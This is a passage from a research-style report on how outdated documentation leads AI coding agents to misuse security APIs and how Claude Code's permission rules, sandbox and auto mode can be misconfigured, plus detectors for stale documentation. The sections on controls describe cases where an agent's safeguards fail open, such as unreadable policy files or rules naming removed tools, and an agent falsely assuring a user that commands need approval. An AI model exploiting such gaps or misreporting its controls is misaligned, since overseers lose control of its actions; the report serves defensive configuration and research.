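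The programs for two of the functions also showed outdated knowledge directly. For fingerprint login, most of the valid programs used an API that Google had deprecated in 2018, three years before GPT-4's training cutoff. For the tampering check, most used one that Google deprecated in 2023, after the cutoff, so GPT-4's training data could not have included the deprecation. Mousavi and colleagues counted both as a wrong choice of API and left these programs out of the 70% misuse rate. That rate therefore excludes the clearest cases of outdated knowledge, although these two functions account for only 54 of the 1,057 valid programs.

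In some responses, GPT-4 wrote code that hashed data with MD5 but recommended SHA-256 in the text below, so a developer who copied only the code would miss that advice.

### What an old iteration count costs

PBKDF2, the password-protection method mentioned earlier, shows how much can depend on one outdated number. It applies a keyed hash function, here called PRF, over and over:

```
U1 = PRF(password, salt + block number)
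U2 = PRF(password, U1)
...
Uc = PRF(password, Uc-1)
result = U1 xor U2 xor ... xor Uc
```

The iteration count *c* is the number of steps. Each step needs the output of the one before, so there is no known way to skip ahead. A website runs the steps once per login, but an attacker who has stolen the password database must run them for every guess.

*PKCS #5* (Kaliski, 2000), which introduced PBKDF2, recommended at least 1,000 iterations because this would slow attackers considerably without noticeably delaying users. OWASP now recommends 600,000. In *PBKDF2 work factors increased*, a discussion that KevinAtSesam (2025) opened on OWASP's issue tracker, a contributor calculated that 591,047 iterations would limit one high-end graphics card to 10,000 guesses per second, then rounded up. *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026), a draft for the internet standards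 body IETF, also sets a minimum of 600,000 and lists OWASP's guidance among its sources.

The work per guess is proportional to the iteration count, so a guess at the old setting of 1,000 iterations takes 1/600 as much work as one at 600,000. The same card could make about 6 million guesses per second at the old setting.

| Attack on one user's password | 1,000 iterations | 600,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
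| Try a list of one billion likely passwords | under 3 minutes | 28 hours |
| Try every password of eight lower-case letters | 10 hours | 242 days |

These times are for one card, and an attacker can rent many. The old setting makes little difference for a password like "123456", which an attacker would guess at once under either setting, or for a long random password, which would be impractical to guess under either. It matters for the many passwords in between, where a factor of 600 is worth nearly as much as two extra random letters (26 × 26 = 676 combinations).

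An agent might not find the new number even in the newest version of the standard. *PKCS #5*, version 2.1 (Moriarty, Kaliski and Rusch, 2017), which replaced Kaliski's document, still gives a minimum of 1,000, quoted from 2010 NIST guidance. It also quotes NIST's principle that the count should be as high as users can tolerate, and mentions 10 million for especially critical keys. The principle is much less outdated than the minimum, but a number is easier to copy into a function call.

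Product documentation has the same problem. In February 2026, a user setting up WSO2 Identity Server, a program that manages logins, followed its documentation and found a PBKDF2 iteration count of 10,000. The user's proposal, *Increase PBKDF2 iteration count to OWASP recommendations* (samdescole, 2026), would raise the count to OWASP's figure of 600,000 in both the configuration and the documentation. Each password guess takes one-sixtieth as much computation with 10,000 iterations as with 600,000.

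An agent that replaces 1,000 with 600,000 in a new program has corrected the setting but may still be using the second-best function. For new systems, Whited recommends the function Argon2, which also makes every guess use a large amount of memory. The draft recommends PBKDF2 for password storage only where a US government standard for cryptography requires it.

Mousavi and colleagues' benchmark would not detect this example. It counts fewer than 1,000 iterations as misuse, so a program with exactly 1,000 passes. Security tests also contain recommended values, which go out of date like the ones in manuals.

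### Newer models with documents to consult

In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) repeated the benchmark's tasks for Java's standard library with GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, an older model with downloadable weights. The tasks covered 12 security functions, with three task descriptions for each. From each model, the researchers collected 30 programs per description under each of 11 conditions, or 23,760 programs in total.

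They called a program valid if it compiled and used the required API. *Conditional misuse* is the share of valid programs in which they detected misuse. *Joint yield* is the share of all attempts that produced a valid program without detected misuse. Joint yield is needed because a model could lower its conditional misuse by failing to produce valid programs for the hard tasks.

Given only the task description, Llama produced 973 valid programs in 1,080 attempts, and 569 of them contained misuse. Its conditional misuse rate was 58.5%, and its joint yield (the share of all attempts that produced a valid program without misuse) was 37.4%. GPT-5.5 produced 1,019 valid programs, 373 of them with misuse, for a conditional misuse rate of 36.6% and a joint yield of 59.8%.

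In the other conditions, the prompt also contained a security instruction or passages from a collection of 2,954. The collection included Java's reference documentation, official developer guides, general OWASP advice, 20 secure code examples and 13 misuse patterns, which are short passages that each describe a mistake, its consequences and how to avoid it. The table shows conditional misuse, with some values calculated from the reductions Lu and colleagues report.

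| Added to the task description | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| Security instruction | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| Passages from a keyword search | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| Passages from three embedding searches | 25.8–29.5% | 5.6–14.2% |
| Passages chosen by a researcher | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| Reference documentation only | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Developer guides only | 39.4% | 14.0% |
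| Code examples only | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| Misuse patterns only | 29.5% | 0.0% |

The security instruction told the model to write secure, modern code and to avoid insecure or outdated algorithms, without naming any. It roughly halved misuse by GPT-5.5 but had only a small effect on Llama. Embedding searches helped both models much more, and the best one raised GPT-5.5's joint yield from 59.8% to 91.4%.

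Reference documentation helped least of the four sources that the researchers tested separately. This is likely because a reference page explains which values a function accepts, and Java still accepts many weak ones so that old programs keep working. The ranking is uncertain, though, because a different selection of tasks could have changed most of it. Compared with searching the whole collection, the only difference that clearly exceeded this uncertainty was that GPT-5.5 did better with misuse patterns alone.

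With those patterns, Lu and colleagues found no misuse in any of GPT-5.5's 1,016 valid programs. The result shows that GPT-5.5 can follow a specific warning, which Llama did much less reliably. But the 13 patterns describe the same 13 types of mistake that the researchers were looking for, so the result doesn't show that the warnings prevent mistakes missing from the list. And if a warning gives 1,000 as the minimum iteration count, a model can follow it and still choose a value that is 600 times too low.

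GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning switched off and had to write each program in a single reply. A coding agent normally reasons, compiles its code and corrects it, so its results might be better than these figures. Compiling alone would not reveal most of the misuse, since every program counted here had already compiled.

Most of the documents described Java 21, and the researchers had screened the code examples for known misuse. The experiment therefore measures how far good documents can correct a model's habits, but not how much damage an outdated document would do.

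### Agents working on larger projects

All these programs consisted of a single Java class. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) has the broadest data on larger projects, covering 4,022 pull requests by coding agents. The researchers looked for "security smells", which are patterns that suggest a weakness without proving one. They used a language model as the judge and also analysed cases by hand. They found at least one smell in 38.9% of the pull requests.

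That figure is weak evidence about security APIs, because 82.3% of the smells concerned the supply chain, meaning the outside code and tools on which a project depends. The findings on passwords and keys are closer to Mousavi and colleagues' misuse types. Hard-coded credentials made up 99.6% of the smells rated critical. But human collaborators had introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked secrets, so attributing everything in an agent's pull requests to the agent would be wrong in most of these cases. Automated and human reviews together missed 81.1% of the secrets before the code was merged.

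A smaller test shows a kind of mistake that a single-class program can hardly contain. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that DryRun Security had three agents build two applications, a family allergy tracker and a racing game, in 30 pull requests. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the prompts contained no security guidance. DryRun found at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30 pull requests, but it sells the tool it used to find them, so the rate deserves some suspicion.

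In every version of both applications, the agents wrote code for rate limiting, which restricts how often somebody can try to log in, but never connected it to the application. In the game, they correctly checked users' identities on ordinary web requests but not on WebSockets, the connections that stay open to carry live game data. All the logins through outside services lacked OAuth's `state` parameter, as GPT-4's had in 2023.

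### How much misuse outdated text causes

Outdated text could have caused a mistake only if the code was once acceptable. Of Mousavi and colleagues' 20 misuse types, only about four clearly meet this condition: short keys, MD5 and SHA-1 as hash functions, message authentication codes based on them, and OAuth without PKCE, which didn't exist as a standard before 2015. Using fewer than 1,000 iterations doesn't meet it, because Kaliski's document advised against that in 2000. Most of the other types, like much of the bad advice on Stack Overflow, were wrong from the start.

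A few types of misuse can still account for many programs. For the digital signature tasks, for example, the only type that Mousavi and colleagues describe is short keys. More than half of GPT-4's signature programs contained misuse, so outdated key lengths probably explain most of it. The researchers suggest the same cause, noting that these lengths were once considered secure and remain in unmaintained code.

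In Lu and colleagues' experiment, neither model made a detected mistake in the signature tasks or in asymmetric encryption, even without documents. Newer models now seem to follow current practice, at least for key lengths. GPT-5.5 still had substantial trouble with key derivation, key storage and secure connections, where most of the listed mistakes were never good practice.

This suggests that outdated text causes a minority of the misuse that researchers now detect. It may cause a larger share of the misuse they miss, because a benchmark that accepts 1,000 iterations doesn't count programs that use 1,000 as misuse.

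Three other causes probably matter more for the detected mistakes, and one is insecure examples. GPT-4 misused Java's cryptography API in 62% of its programs, and an earlier study of open-source Java projects, cited by Mousavi and colleagues, found misuse in 64% of uses. The similar rates don't prove that GPT-4 imitates insecure examples, but Sun and colleagues' experiment, which placed insecure code nearby, is stronger evidence. Insecure code could have the same effect even if it were brand new.

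Another cause is that the task doesn't state the security requirement. A request to "store the user's password" leaves the function, the salt and the iteration count to the model. Singh et al. (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, compared login code from several coding tools under four kinds of prompt. Google's Antigravity, Cursor and Codex set no maximum password length under two of the prompts, but did set one under another. (Without a maximum, an attacker can slow a server down by submitting enormous passwords.)

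Lu and colleagues' security instruction is further evidence for this cause. It gave GPT-5.5 no facts about Java, yet misuse fell by half, so the model must already have known a better way in the cases that improved. This doesn't fully rule out an effect of old text, because a model may know the current practice and still default to the old one, as with ordinary library functions.

The third cause is an omitted step. For example, DryRun's agents wrote rate limiting but never connected it. They evidently knew about the safeguard, so newer documentation would probably not have helped.

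*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) also suggests causes other than outdated text. Of the vulnerabilities it found in code from language models, 38.3% exposed sensitive information, nearly always because the code left debug mode on or showed users internal error details. Another 21.1% involved poorly protected credentials, such as passwords stored in plain text or hashed without a salt. Some programs left debug mode on but included the correct advice, in a comment beside the setting, for the developer to turn it off before release.

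### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of the studies discussed here gave an agent outdated documentation of a security control and measured the result. Weng and colleagues used outdated function signatures, Xu and Wu used coding conventions, and Lu and colleagues used current security documents. An experiment could combine their methods to test this.

It would need tasks in which the recommended setting has changed and the old setting still runs, as with PBKDF2. For each task, the agent would receive one of four documents:

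- the current page
- the same page from before the change
- an unrelated page of similar length
- no page

The researchers would also vary whether the task states the security requirement, and whether similar code in the project is secure, insecure or absent. This gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. If misuse is more common with the old page than with no page, the old page is causing the increase. If misuse disappears once the task states the requirement, the request was incomplete. If misuse is more common when the similar code is insecure, the agent is copying that code. The unrelated page shows whether any extra text distracts the agent.

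The researchers would need to record where each flaw came from as well as whether the final program is secure. A hard-coded salt is probably a separate mistake from following the old page, but an iteration count of 1,000 may have come from either the page or the model's training. To tell which, the researchers could replace the number on the page with an equally weak one that no tutorial uses, such as 1,370. If 1,370 then appears in the program, it almost certainly came from the page. They would also have to attack the running program, because a search of the code could find a rate limiter without revealing that nothing calls it.

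The agents should work as they normally do, with reasoning switched on and, in some runs, access to the web. Otherwise, the experiment would miss cases in which an agent notices that a page is old and looks for a newer one. Even with this setup, the experiment couldn't measure the effect of old text in the training data. That would require training otherwise identical models with and without the old text, which is realistic only for small models.

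Even a clear result would not show what share of all misuse comes from outdated documents, because that share also depends on how often agents encounter them. Suppose agents misuse an API in 20% of tasks without an outdated document and in 60% of tasks with one, and encounter one in 10% of tasks. The overall misuse rate is then 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%. Without outdated documents it would be 20%, so they account for four of the 24 percentage points, or a sixth of all misuse. If agents encountered them in half of all tasks, the overall rate would be 40% and outdated documents would account for half of all misuse.

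## Documentation of the controls placed on the agent itself

A second set of safeguards limits what an agent can do on the developer's computer while it writes a program. Somebody has to configure these too, often from a manual, a blog post or an agent's advice. For Claude Code, this guidance goes out of date quickly. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation index listed 203 pages on November 12, and that Anthropic had added 41 pages and removed 29 since August 23.

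### Instructions, permission rules and the sandbox

Claude Code has three main layers of control.

| Layer | What applies it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions, such as CLAUDE.md | The model, which may not comply | Whatever the text asks for |
| Permission rules | The harness, before a tool runs | Claude Code's tools, including file reading, shell commands and web access |
| Sandbox | The operating system, while a command runs | Files and network connections of shell commands and the programs they start |

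A permission rule names a tool and, optionally, certain uses of it. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user, and an allow rule lets the action run without asking the user. Anthropic states that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific.

Suppose a team denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers all commands for Amazon's cloud, and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which only lists stored files. When the agent tries to list the files, Claude Code checks the deny rule first and blocks the command. A team that expected the narrower rule to take precedence soon notices, because the agent can't do its work.

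Rules for shell commands compare text, so they cover the usual way of writing a command. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox for restrictions that must hold. But the sandbox doesn't restrict Claude Code's own file-reading tool, which is subject to permission rules. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox limits everything Claude reads.

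*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a similar separation in Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built. Crewroom treats the model's reply as a request. A permission layer decides whether the requested action may run, and a sandbox limits what each command can reach. Joshi tested Crewroom on 25 of the 30 items in a checklist, and 11 held while 14 did not.

One of the 14 was that the harness decides refusals first, which corresponds to Claude Code's deny-first order. An item fails if any tested part of it fails, so Crewroom may still apply the order correctly in most cases. But a developer who read the design rule as a description of the software would be wrong. The same is true of the planned dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian found in instruction files.

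### Names that no longer do anything

Outdated documentation of a renamed setting does little harm if the old name still works. Anthropic renamed Claude Code's "default" permission mode to "Manual" in July 2026, and the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, list both names as valid settings.

Claude Code accepts the deny rule `Grep(docs/**)`, which appears to keep the Grep search tool out of the `docs` folder, but never applies the rule to searches. The rule that works is `Read(docs/**)`. Rules that give a path for MultiEdit, an older editing tool, also match nothing, and a `.claudeignore` file does nothing.

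Claude Code warns at startup if a deny or ask rule names an unknown tool, which usually catches misspellings. Anthropic exempts the names of tools it has removed, so a rule copied from an old manual may not produce a warning. This is harmless if nothing has replaced the removed tool, but if a new tool does the same work under another name, the old rule doesn't restrict it.

An outdated value can also affect the settings around it. A copy of the changelog at changelogs-info records a fix for a bug in which one old value invalidated an entire settings file. Any deny rules in that file would presumably have stopped working too.

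### Rules with a different scope than expected

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* manual page included `Bash(git * main)` in a sample list of allow rules. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule allows any git command ending in `main`, including ones that change or publish code. The page noted that the rule also matches pushes, which the sample blocked separately. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules of this form, so an agent that learned the old sample would write a rule that triggers the warning.

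In the same version, a path with a single leading slash started at the project's root folder. Anthropic now says the starting point depends on which settings file contains the rule. In a user's personal settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` protects a `secrets` folder inside `~/.claude`, not the one in the project. Someone who relied on the older description could leave the project's secrets unprotected without seeing an error. The current page gives no version for this change, so the older description may have been incomplete from the start.

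The older page also stated that deny rules always take precedence. Some extensions that users install themselves are now an exception, but organisations can prevent this with centrally managed settings.

### A default that changed twice

Until August 2026, interactive sessions started in Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the actions instead. Both Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* explain that auto mode had to be switched on when Anthropic introduced it.

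| Version | Starting mode of an interactive session |
|---|---|
| Before 2.1.228 (2.1.233 on Windows) | Manual |
| From 2.1.228, announced for August 14, 2026 | Auto on most paid individual plans and on Team plans |
| From 2.1.283, released between late August and early November | Auto on every plan |

Anthropic's current manual gives these versions. An intermediate copy, *Choose a permission mode*, still describes the auto default as limited to the Pro, Max and Team plans. Neither page has a revision date, so they don't show how long the manual lagged behind the software.

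A team that read the old documentation and never set a mode may still expect a person to approve each command. Claude Code shows a notice only the first time a session starts with the new default, which asks for approval less often.

The new default may be safer for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. Only 13.6% of them refused it, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The people most likely to lose protection are those who did read the prompts, for example when changing a production system. Anthropic still recommends that people review such changes themselves.

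The dates are clearer for a change to the settings that organisations send to their developers' computers. Anthropic recorded in its October 31 changelog that these settings now apply without an approval prompt for Team and Enterprise users. Soldani checked the handbook against Anthropic's documentation on November 12 but still writes that some of the settings take effect only after the developer accepts a dialog. This may be true for other kinds of login, but for Team and Enterprise users the handbook was 12 days behind the software. The manual pages that Soldani relied on may also have been out of date.

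The handbook has twice changed its answer on whether agents started for a scripted workflow skip permission prompts when the session that started them does. The first edition, of August 23, said that they do. A revision three days later said that they never do. The November edition says that they do, and notes that Anthropic's page no longer contains the statement behind the August revision. Anyone who still relies on that revision will underestimate what these agents can do without asking.

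### Which way a broken setting fails

An organisation can deploy managed settings, which developers can't override in their own settings files. If a managed setting is damaged, Claude Code may fail closed by refusing to start or enforcing the strictest reading, or fail open by carrying on without it. Soldani lists many such cases, citing Anthropic's documentation, including these:

| Problem | Result | Fails |
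|---|---|---|
| The policy file is not valid JSON (the format of the settings) | Claude Code refuses to start | Closed |
| The operating system denies access to the policy file, and there is no other policy | Sessions start without a policy | Open |
| A disk error prevents reading the policy file, and there is no other policy | Sessions exit at startup | Closed |
| The list of blocked models is entirely invalid | The list blocks nothing | Open |
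| The deny list in the permission rules is unreadable | Claude Code also withholds the allow rules beside it | Closed |
| The list of allowed tool servers is invalid | Claude Code admits no server that a user adds | Closed |

A typo in the policy file can therefore stop every session on a computer, but sessions still run if the file has the wrong access rights. An administrator who tightens those rights to protect the file could accidentally switch the policy off, and the only sign would be a line in the output of Claude Code's status and diagnostic commands.

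The table in Soldani's chapter shows that the deny list in the permission rules fails closed, so the chapter's summary that deny lists fail open is too broad. Anthropic describes similar behaviour for single rules. If a deny rule contains a path that Claude Code can't use as a pattern, the rule still protects that exact path, and an allow rule with the same fault approves nothing.

Auto mode also fails closed. If Anthropic's server is reviewing the actions and returns no verdict on one of them, Claude Code denies that action. Anthropic lists a response that breaks off early as one cause of a missing verdict.

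Failing open can be a deliberate choice, since a safeguard that stops all work may also do harm. The release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.83* introduced `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, a setting that makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, "instead of running unsandboxed". Soldani reports that Claude Code ignores an invalid value for this setting, so that a mistake can't stop sessions across a whole company. If the sandbox then fails to start, Claude Code can run without it, which the setting was meant to prevent.

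Whether an error makes a control too strict or too loose may also depend on the software version. The handbook's first edition contained a sample policy with the line `"strictKnownMarketplaces": true`, intended to restrict where developers can get plugins. The setting requires a list, so `true` is invalid. Claude Code 2.1.277 and later versions treat it as an empty list and block every source, while earlier versions drop the setting and block nothing.

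The same policy required Claude Code to accept only tool servers on the organisation's list, but included no list. As a result, Claude Code accepted every server that the organisation hadn't explicitly blocked.

The November edition corrects both mistakes, but its new sample sets the minimum version at 2.1.241, which is older than several of the fail-closed behaviours in the table. Claude Code 2.1.259 was the first version to refuse to start with an invalid policy file, and 2.1.282 was the first to withhold allow rules when the accompanying deny list is unreadable. A company that copies the sample could still have computers running versions that lack these behaviours.

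### Wrong settings and wrong beliefs

Outdated documentation of a control can lead to a wrong setting, which changes what the agent can do. It can also lead to a false belief about a control that is working as configured.

The handbook's sample policy shows that published guidance can contain a wrong setting, although these lines were wrong from the start rather than outdated. Soldani drafted the handbook with help from Claude Code and Codex but doesn't say who wrote the policy, so it isn't clear whether an agent made the mistake.

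Broad permission rules are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Of all active users, 5% had allowed any command and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. These figures don't show whether users misunderstood the rules or just wanted fewer interruptions, or whether outdated text contributed. None of these sources tested how often an agent misconfigures its own controls after reading an old manual.

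An agent's false belief about a permission rule causes harm through what the agent or the user does next, because the belief can't loosen the rule itself. For example, an agent that wrongly believes Claude Code asks before every shell command may assure a user that no command will run without approval, and the user may then leave an auto-mode session unattended.

A person or agent may also wrongly believe that a control doesn't exist. While preparing the handbook, Soldani had a program summarise Anthropic's documentation. According to the summary, `/sandbox`, the command that opens the sandbox settings, did not exist, although the documentation described it. Someone who trusted the summary might have worked without a sandbox. The documentation was already current, so updating it would not have prevented the error.

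The harness can give the model false information. One item on Joshi's checklist requires every claim in the prompt to be true for the current session, and Crewroom failed it. The item isn't limited to claims about safety controls, so the failure doesn't show that the model was given false information about one.

The University of Vermont offers no count to support its statement about the most common mistake. Its article, last updated on August 31, may also mislead readers about the sandbox. It states that a setting that allows reading a file overrides one that forbids it. According to Soldani's November edition, the setting with the more specific path takes precedence, so an organisation can allow reading a home folder while blocking the password files in it. Readers of the university's article may underestimate how much their deny settings block, which is safer than overestimating it.

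Sometimes the software fails to enforce a control that the manual describes correctly. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) lists a fix for certain prompts whose "don't ask again" option saved a rule that Claude Code then ignored. Users could notice this because Claude Code kept asking. An earlier summary, Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026), lists fixes for deny rules and organisation-wide rules that had not always applied. In those cases, someone who had read the current manual and written the rule correctly could still have been wrong about what it blocked, and only testing the running control would have revealed the error.

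## Detecting outdated documentation

Researchers have built three kinds of detector for documentation that no longer matches the software. The simplest checks whether the code still contains the names used in the text. Another asks a language model whether the text and the code agree. The third turns the text into tests and runs them.

### Looking up names

DOCER, which Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) introduced in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, checks the README file and wiki pages of a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. For each page, it takes these steps:

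1. It extracts everything that looks like a name from the code, such as a function, a class or any text in backticks.
2. It counts how often each name occurred in the code when somebody last edited the page.
3. It counts how often the name occurs in the current code.
4. It reports every name whose count has fallen from at least one to zero.

Step 2 filters out words that were never in the code. A wiki page for glog, Google's logging library, still contained the build setting `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE` after a developer renamed it in the code in June 2018. The maintainer deleted the page after Tan and colleagues reported the old name.

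DOCER reported at least one outdated name in 265 of 918 very popular projects (28.9%) and in 5.4% of Google's projects. On average, the names had been outdated for more than four years. These are counts of alarms, many of which may be false. Tan and colleagues reported some of the alarms to 15 active Google projects, each with at least one alarm they had judged correct. Developers from eight projects replied, and those from four called the report a false alarm. In one of those four projects, the developers had removed a build flag from the code, but some users still needed it to install the software.

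Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, applied DOCER's patterns to 612 instruction files from 356 randomly chosen projects. They compared the current code with the code when each file was first added. Of 18,048 names that the code contained then, 230 (1.27%) had disappeared. These came from 82 projects (23.0%), and the typical affected project had only one missing name.

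One of the researchers inspected 50 of the 230 alarms and found 32 genuine, 12 false and 6 unclear. If that sample is typical, about 0.8% of the names were really stale. The false alarms were mostly ordinary words that had once appeared in the code. Because the method raises false alarms and also misses any name added to the file after its first version, the true share of affected projects could be lower or higher than 23.0%.

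Ghimire and Damian's check of file paths in instruction files shows how much the history helps. Of the sampled paths that their program couldn't find, only 42% were real errors. Among paths that had existed when somebody wrote them down, 30 of 32 were real errors. A detector that reports only such paths would therefore raise few false alarms, but it would miss the paths that were wrong from the start, an estimated 56% of the real errors. Ghimire and Damian suggest checking the file as it's written, while the author still knows what each line is supposed to mean.

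Looking up names takes little enough computation to do after every change. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023) describes a version of DOCER that runs on each pull request and posts a comment if merging the request would leave an outdated name in the documentation. Developers can correct the text or add the name to a list of exceptions.

DOCER can't detect an outdated sentence if all the names in it still exist.

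### Asking a language model

In Hoppscotch, a tool for testing web services, the comment above one function described the return value as the highest index plus one, but the function returned the highest index. Both the comment and the code used the right names, so DOCER would have found nothing. A language model can detect the contradiction by comparing the comment's meaning with what the code does.

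It is hard to get a model to flag outdated documentation without flagging much else. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) first asked models to identify any inconsistencies between functions and their comments. Llama 3.1 70B flagged at least 90% of the functions and GPT-4.1 at least 82%. One major reason was that comments are shorter than code, and the models treated every omitted detail as an inconsistency.

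DocPrism, their detector, has the model fill in a form. The model first summarises the comment and the code, then answers three questions:

- Does the comment describe something that the code doesn't do?
- Do the comment and the code contradict each other?
- Does the code do something that the comment doesn't mention?

An ordinary program then discards the answers to the third question. This works much better than telling the model not to report omissions. In a test on 52 Python functions, a prompt with that instruction flagged 98% of them, while DocPrism flagged 14%.

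Xu and colleagues ran DocPrism with Llama on 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. DocPrism flagged 337 of them (17%). They checked each one by hand and found a real error in 211, a precision of 0.63. At least 11% of the functions therefore had a comment that contradicted the code or described something missing from it.

Faulty reasoning caused 48% of the false alarms. In another 35%, the model lacked information about what some other function did. For example, according to one comment in Python's `requests` library, a function prints "bug information", and the function prints whatever `info()` returns. The model was given only the call to `info()`, so it couldn't determine that this was the bug information. The rest were omissions that had not been filtered out (10%) and cases where the model failed to recognise that the code did what the comment described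 (7%).

The researchers didn't check the functions that DocPrism left unflagged, so its recall on the main dataset is unknown. They had labelled the 52 Python functions in advance, and the paper reports a recall of 0.71 for these. However, its other figures imply that DocPrism found five of the six inconsistent functions, a recall of 0.83. Six functions are too few for a reliable estimate.

Discarding omissions can also leave security problems unreported. If a function connects to a server without checking its certificate, and the comment doesn't mention this, DocPrism is designed not to report the omission.

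An agent that can open other files should make fewer mistakes like the one about `info()`. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tested this kind of audit on a personal collection of notes and scripts that several agents edited daily. The auditing agent could read all the files and their history. It had to find 47 statements known to be stale and 20 errors planted for the test.

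Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 49.6% of the 47 stale statements in an average run and 63.8% in three runs combined. All nine runs, across three different models, missed the same 12 statements. False alarms were rare, with a precision of at least 0.93 in every run. The recall figures may overstate how well the models detect stale statements, because an earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47.

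Across all nine runs, the audits detected every planted wrong schedule and 80% of the planted dead file paths, but only a third of the planted wrong descriptions of what a script does. An agent can find a dead path from a directory listing, but it has to read and understand a script to find that its description is wrong. There were only two such descriptions, so the exact figure means little. The weakness is still worrying because documentation of a safeguard usually describes behaviour.

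### Turning the documentation into tests

Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, avoid relying on a model's judgement of whether text and code agree. Their detector runs the code. For each function, it does the following:

1. A language model reads the function's documentation, lists the behaviours that it describes and writes tests for them, 8.4 on average.
2. CASCADE runs the tests on the existing code. If they don't compile, the model gets three attempts to repair them. If they still don't compile, or if they all pass, CASCADE reports nothing.
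3. If a test fails, the model writes a new version of the function from the documentation, without seeing the original function's code.
4. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new version.
5. It reports a fault if at least one test fails on the existing code and passes on the new version, and no test does the reverse.

CASCADE uses the version written from the documentation to catch bad tests. In Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, the documentation of `startsWithAny` described the comparison as case-insensitive, although the code distinguishes upper and lower case. A test that expects "HELLO world!" to start with "hell" fails on the real function and passes on the version written from the documentation, so CASCADE reports a fault. If the model misreads the documentation and writes a test that requires the text to start with every string in a list instead of at least one, the test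 will probably fail on both versions, in which case CASCADE ignores it.

A test that passes on the real code but fails on the new version suggests that the model wrote the new version badly. CASCADE then reports nothing about that function.

To test this, Kiecker and colleagues read 4,474 changes to Java projects and collected 71 functions whose developers had later corrected the documentation. They added 814 consistent examples: the 71 corrected versions and 743 other functions from the same classes, which they assumed to be consistent. On the 71 faulty and 71 corrected versions, CASCADE had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.21. Without the new version of the function, precision was 0.60 and recall was 0.59. Using the new version therefore removed nearly all the false alarms, but also about two thirds of the correct detections.

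That is a major drawback, but asking the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, directly was barely useful. Its precision was between 0.53 and 0.59, depending on the wording and the context provided, and flagging functions at random would have given 0.50. CASCADE mostly missed faults because the tests didn't compile or didn't cover the behaviour in question, and a stronger model would probably reduce both problems.

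Kiecker and colleagues also used CASCADE on current projects in Java, C# and Rust. They reported 13 previously unknown faults to the maintainers, and 10 have since been fixed. CASCADE raised 74 alarms for the nine projects listed in the paper. Of these, 30 were correct, but 17 of those were too minor to report, so a developer would have read between five and six alarms for each one worth reporting. Most of these runs used an even weaker model, GPT-4o mini.

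One of the 13 faults was in the code. According to its documentation, Bogus, a C# library that generates test data, can produce random numbers between any two limits, but it crashed when the lower limit was very high. A detector can find mismatches between documentation and code, but somebody still has to decide which is wrong. If the documentation for a safeguard requires a permission check that the code lacks, a tool that automatically rewrites the documentation to match the code would remove the only sign that the check is missing.

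### Why rare errors lead to many false alarms

Even a detector that is usually right can produce mostly false alarms when few statements are outdated. Suppose a project's documentation contains 10,000 references to code and 1.27% of them are stale, the raw rate in Treude and Baltes's study. That makes 127 stale references and 9,873 correct ones. A detector with 80% recall would find about 102 of the stale references. The number of false alarms would depend on what share of the correct references it flagged.

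| Correct references flagged | Stale references found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 102 | 99 | 51% |
| 5% | 102 | 494 | 17% |

With the 5% rate, a developer has to read about six alarms to find one stale reference. If only 0.8% of the references are stale, as the manual inspection suggests, even the better detector's precision falls to about 40%.

CASCADE's measurements show the same effect. Its precision was 0.88 on a dataset in which half the functions had faulty documentation. When Kiecker and colleagues added consistent functions until only one in ten was faulty, the same detector's precision fell to 0.39. DocPrism's results suggest that one in ten is a realistic proportion for comments on functions, so 0.39 is the better guide to CASCADE's precision in ordinary use.

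Artificial test data can make a detector look more precise than it is. C4RLLaMA, an earlier detector, was trained on comments paired with a later version of the code, a combination that had never existed in any project. Xu and colleagues measured its precision on such pairs as 0.83. On 500 real Java functions, it flagged all of them, and its precision in a sample was 0.08.

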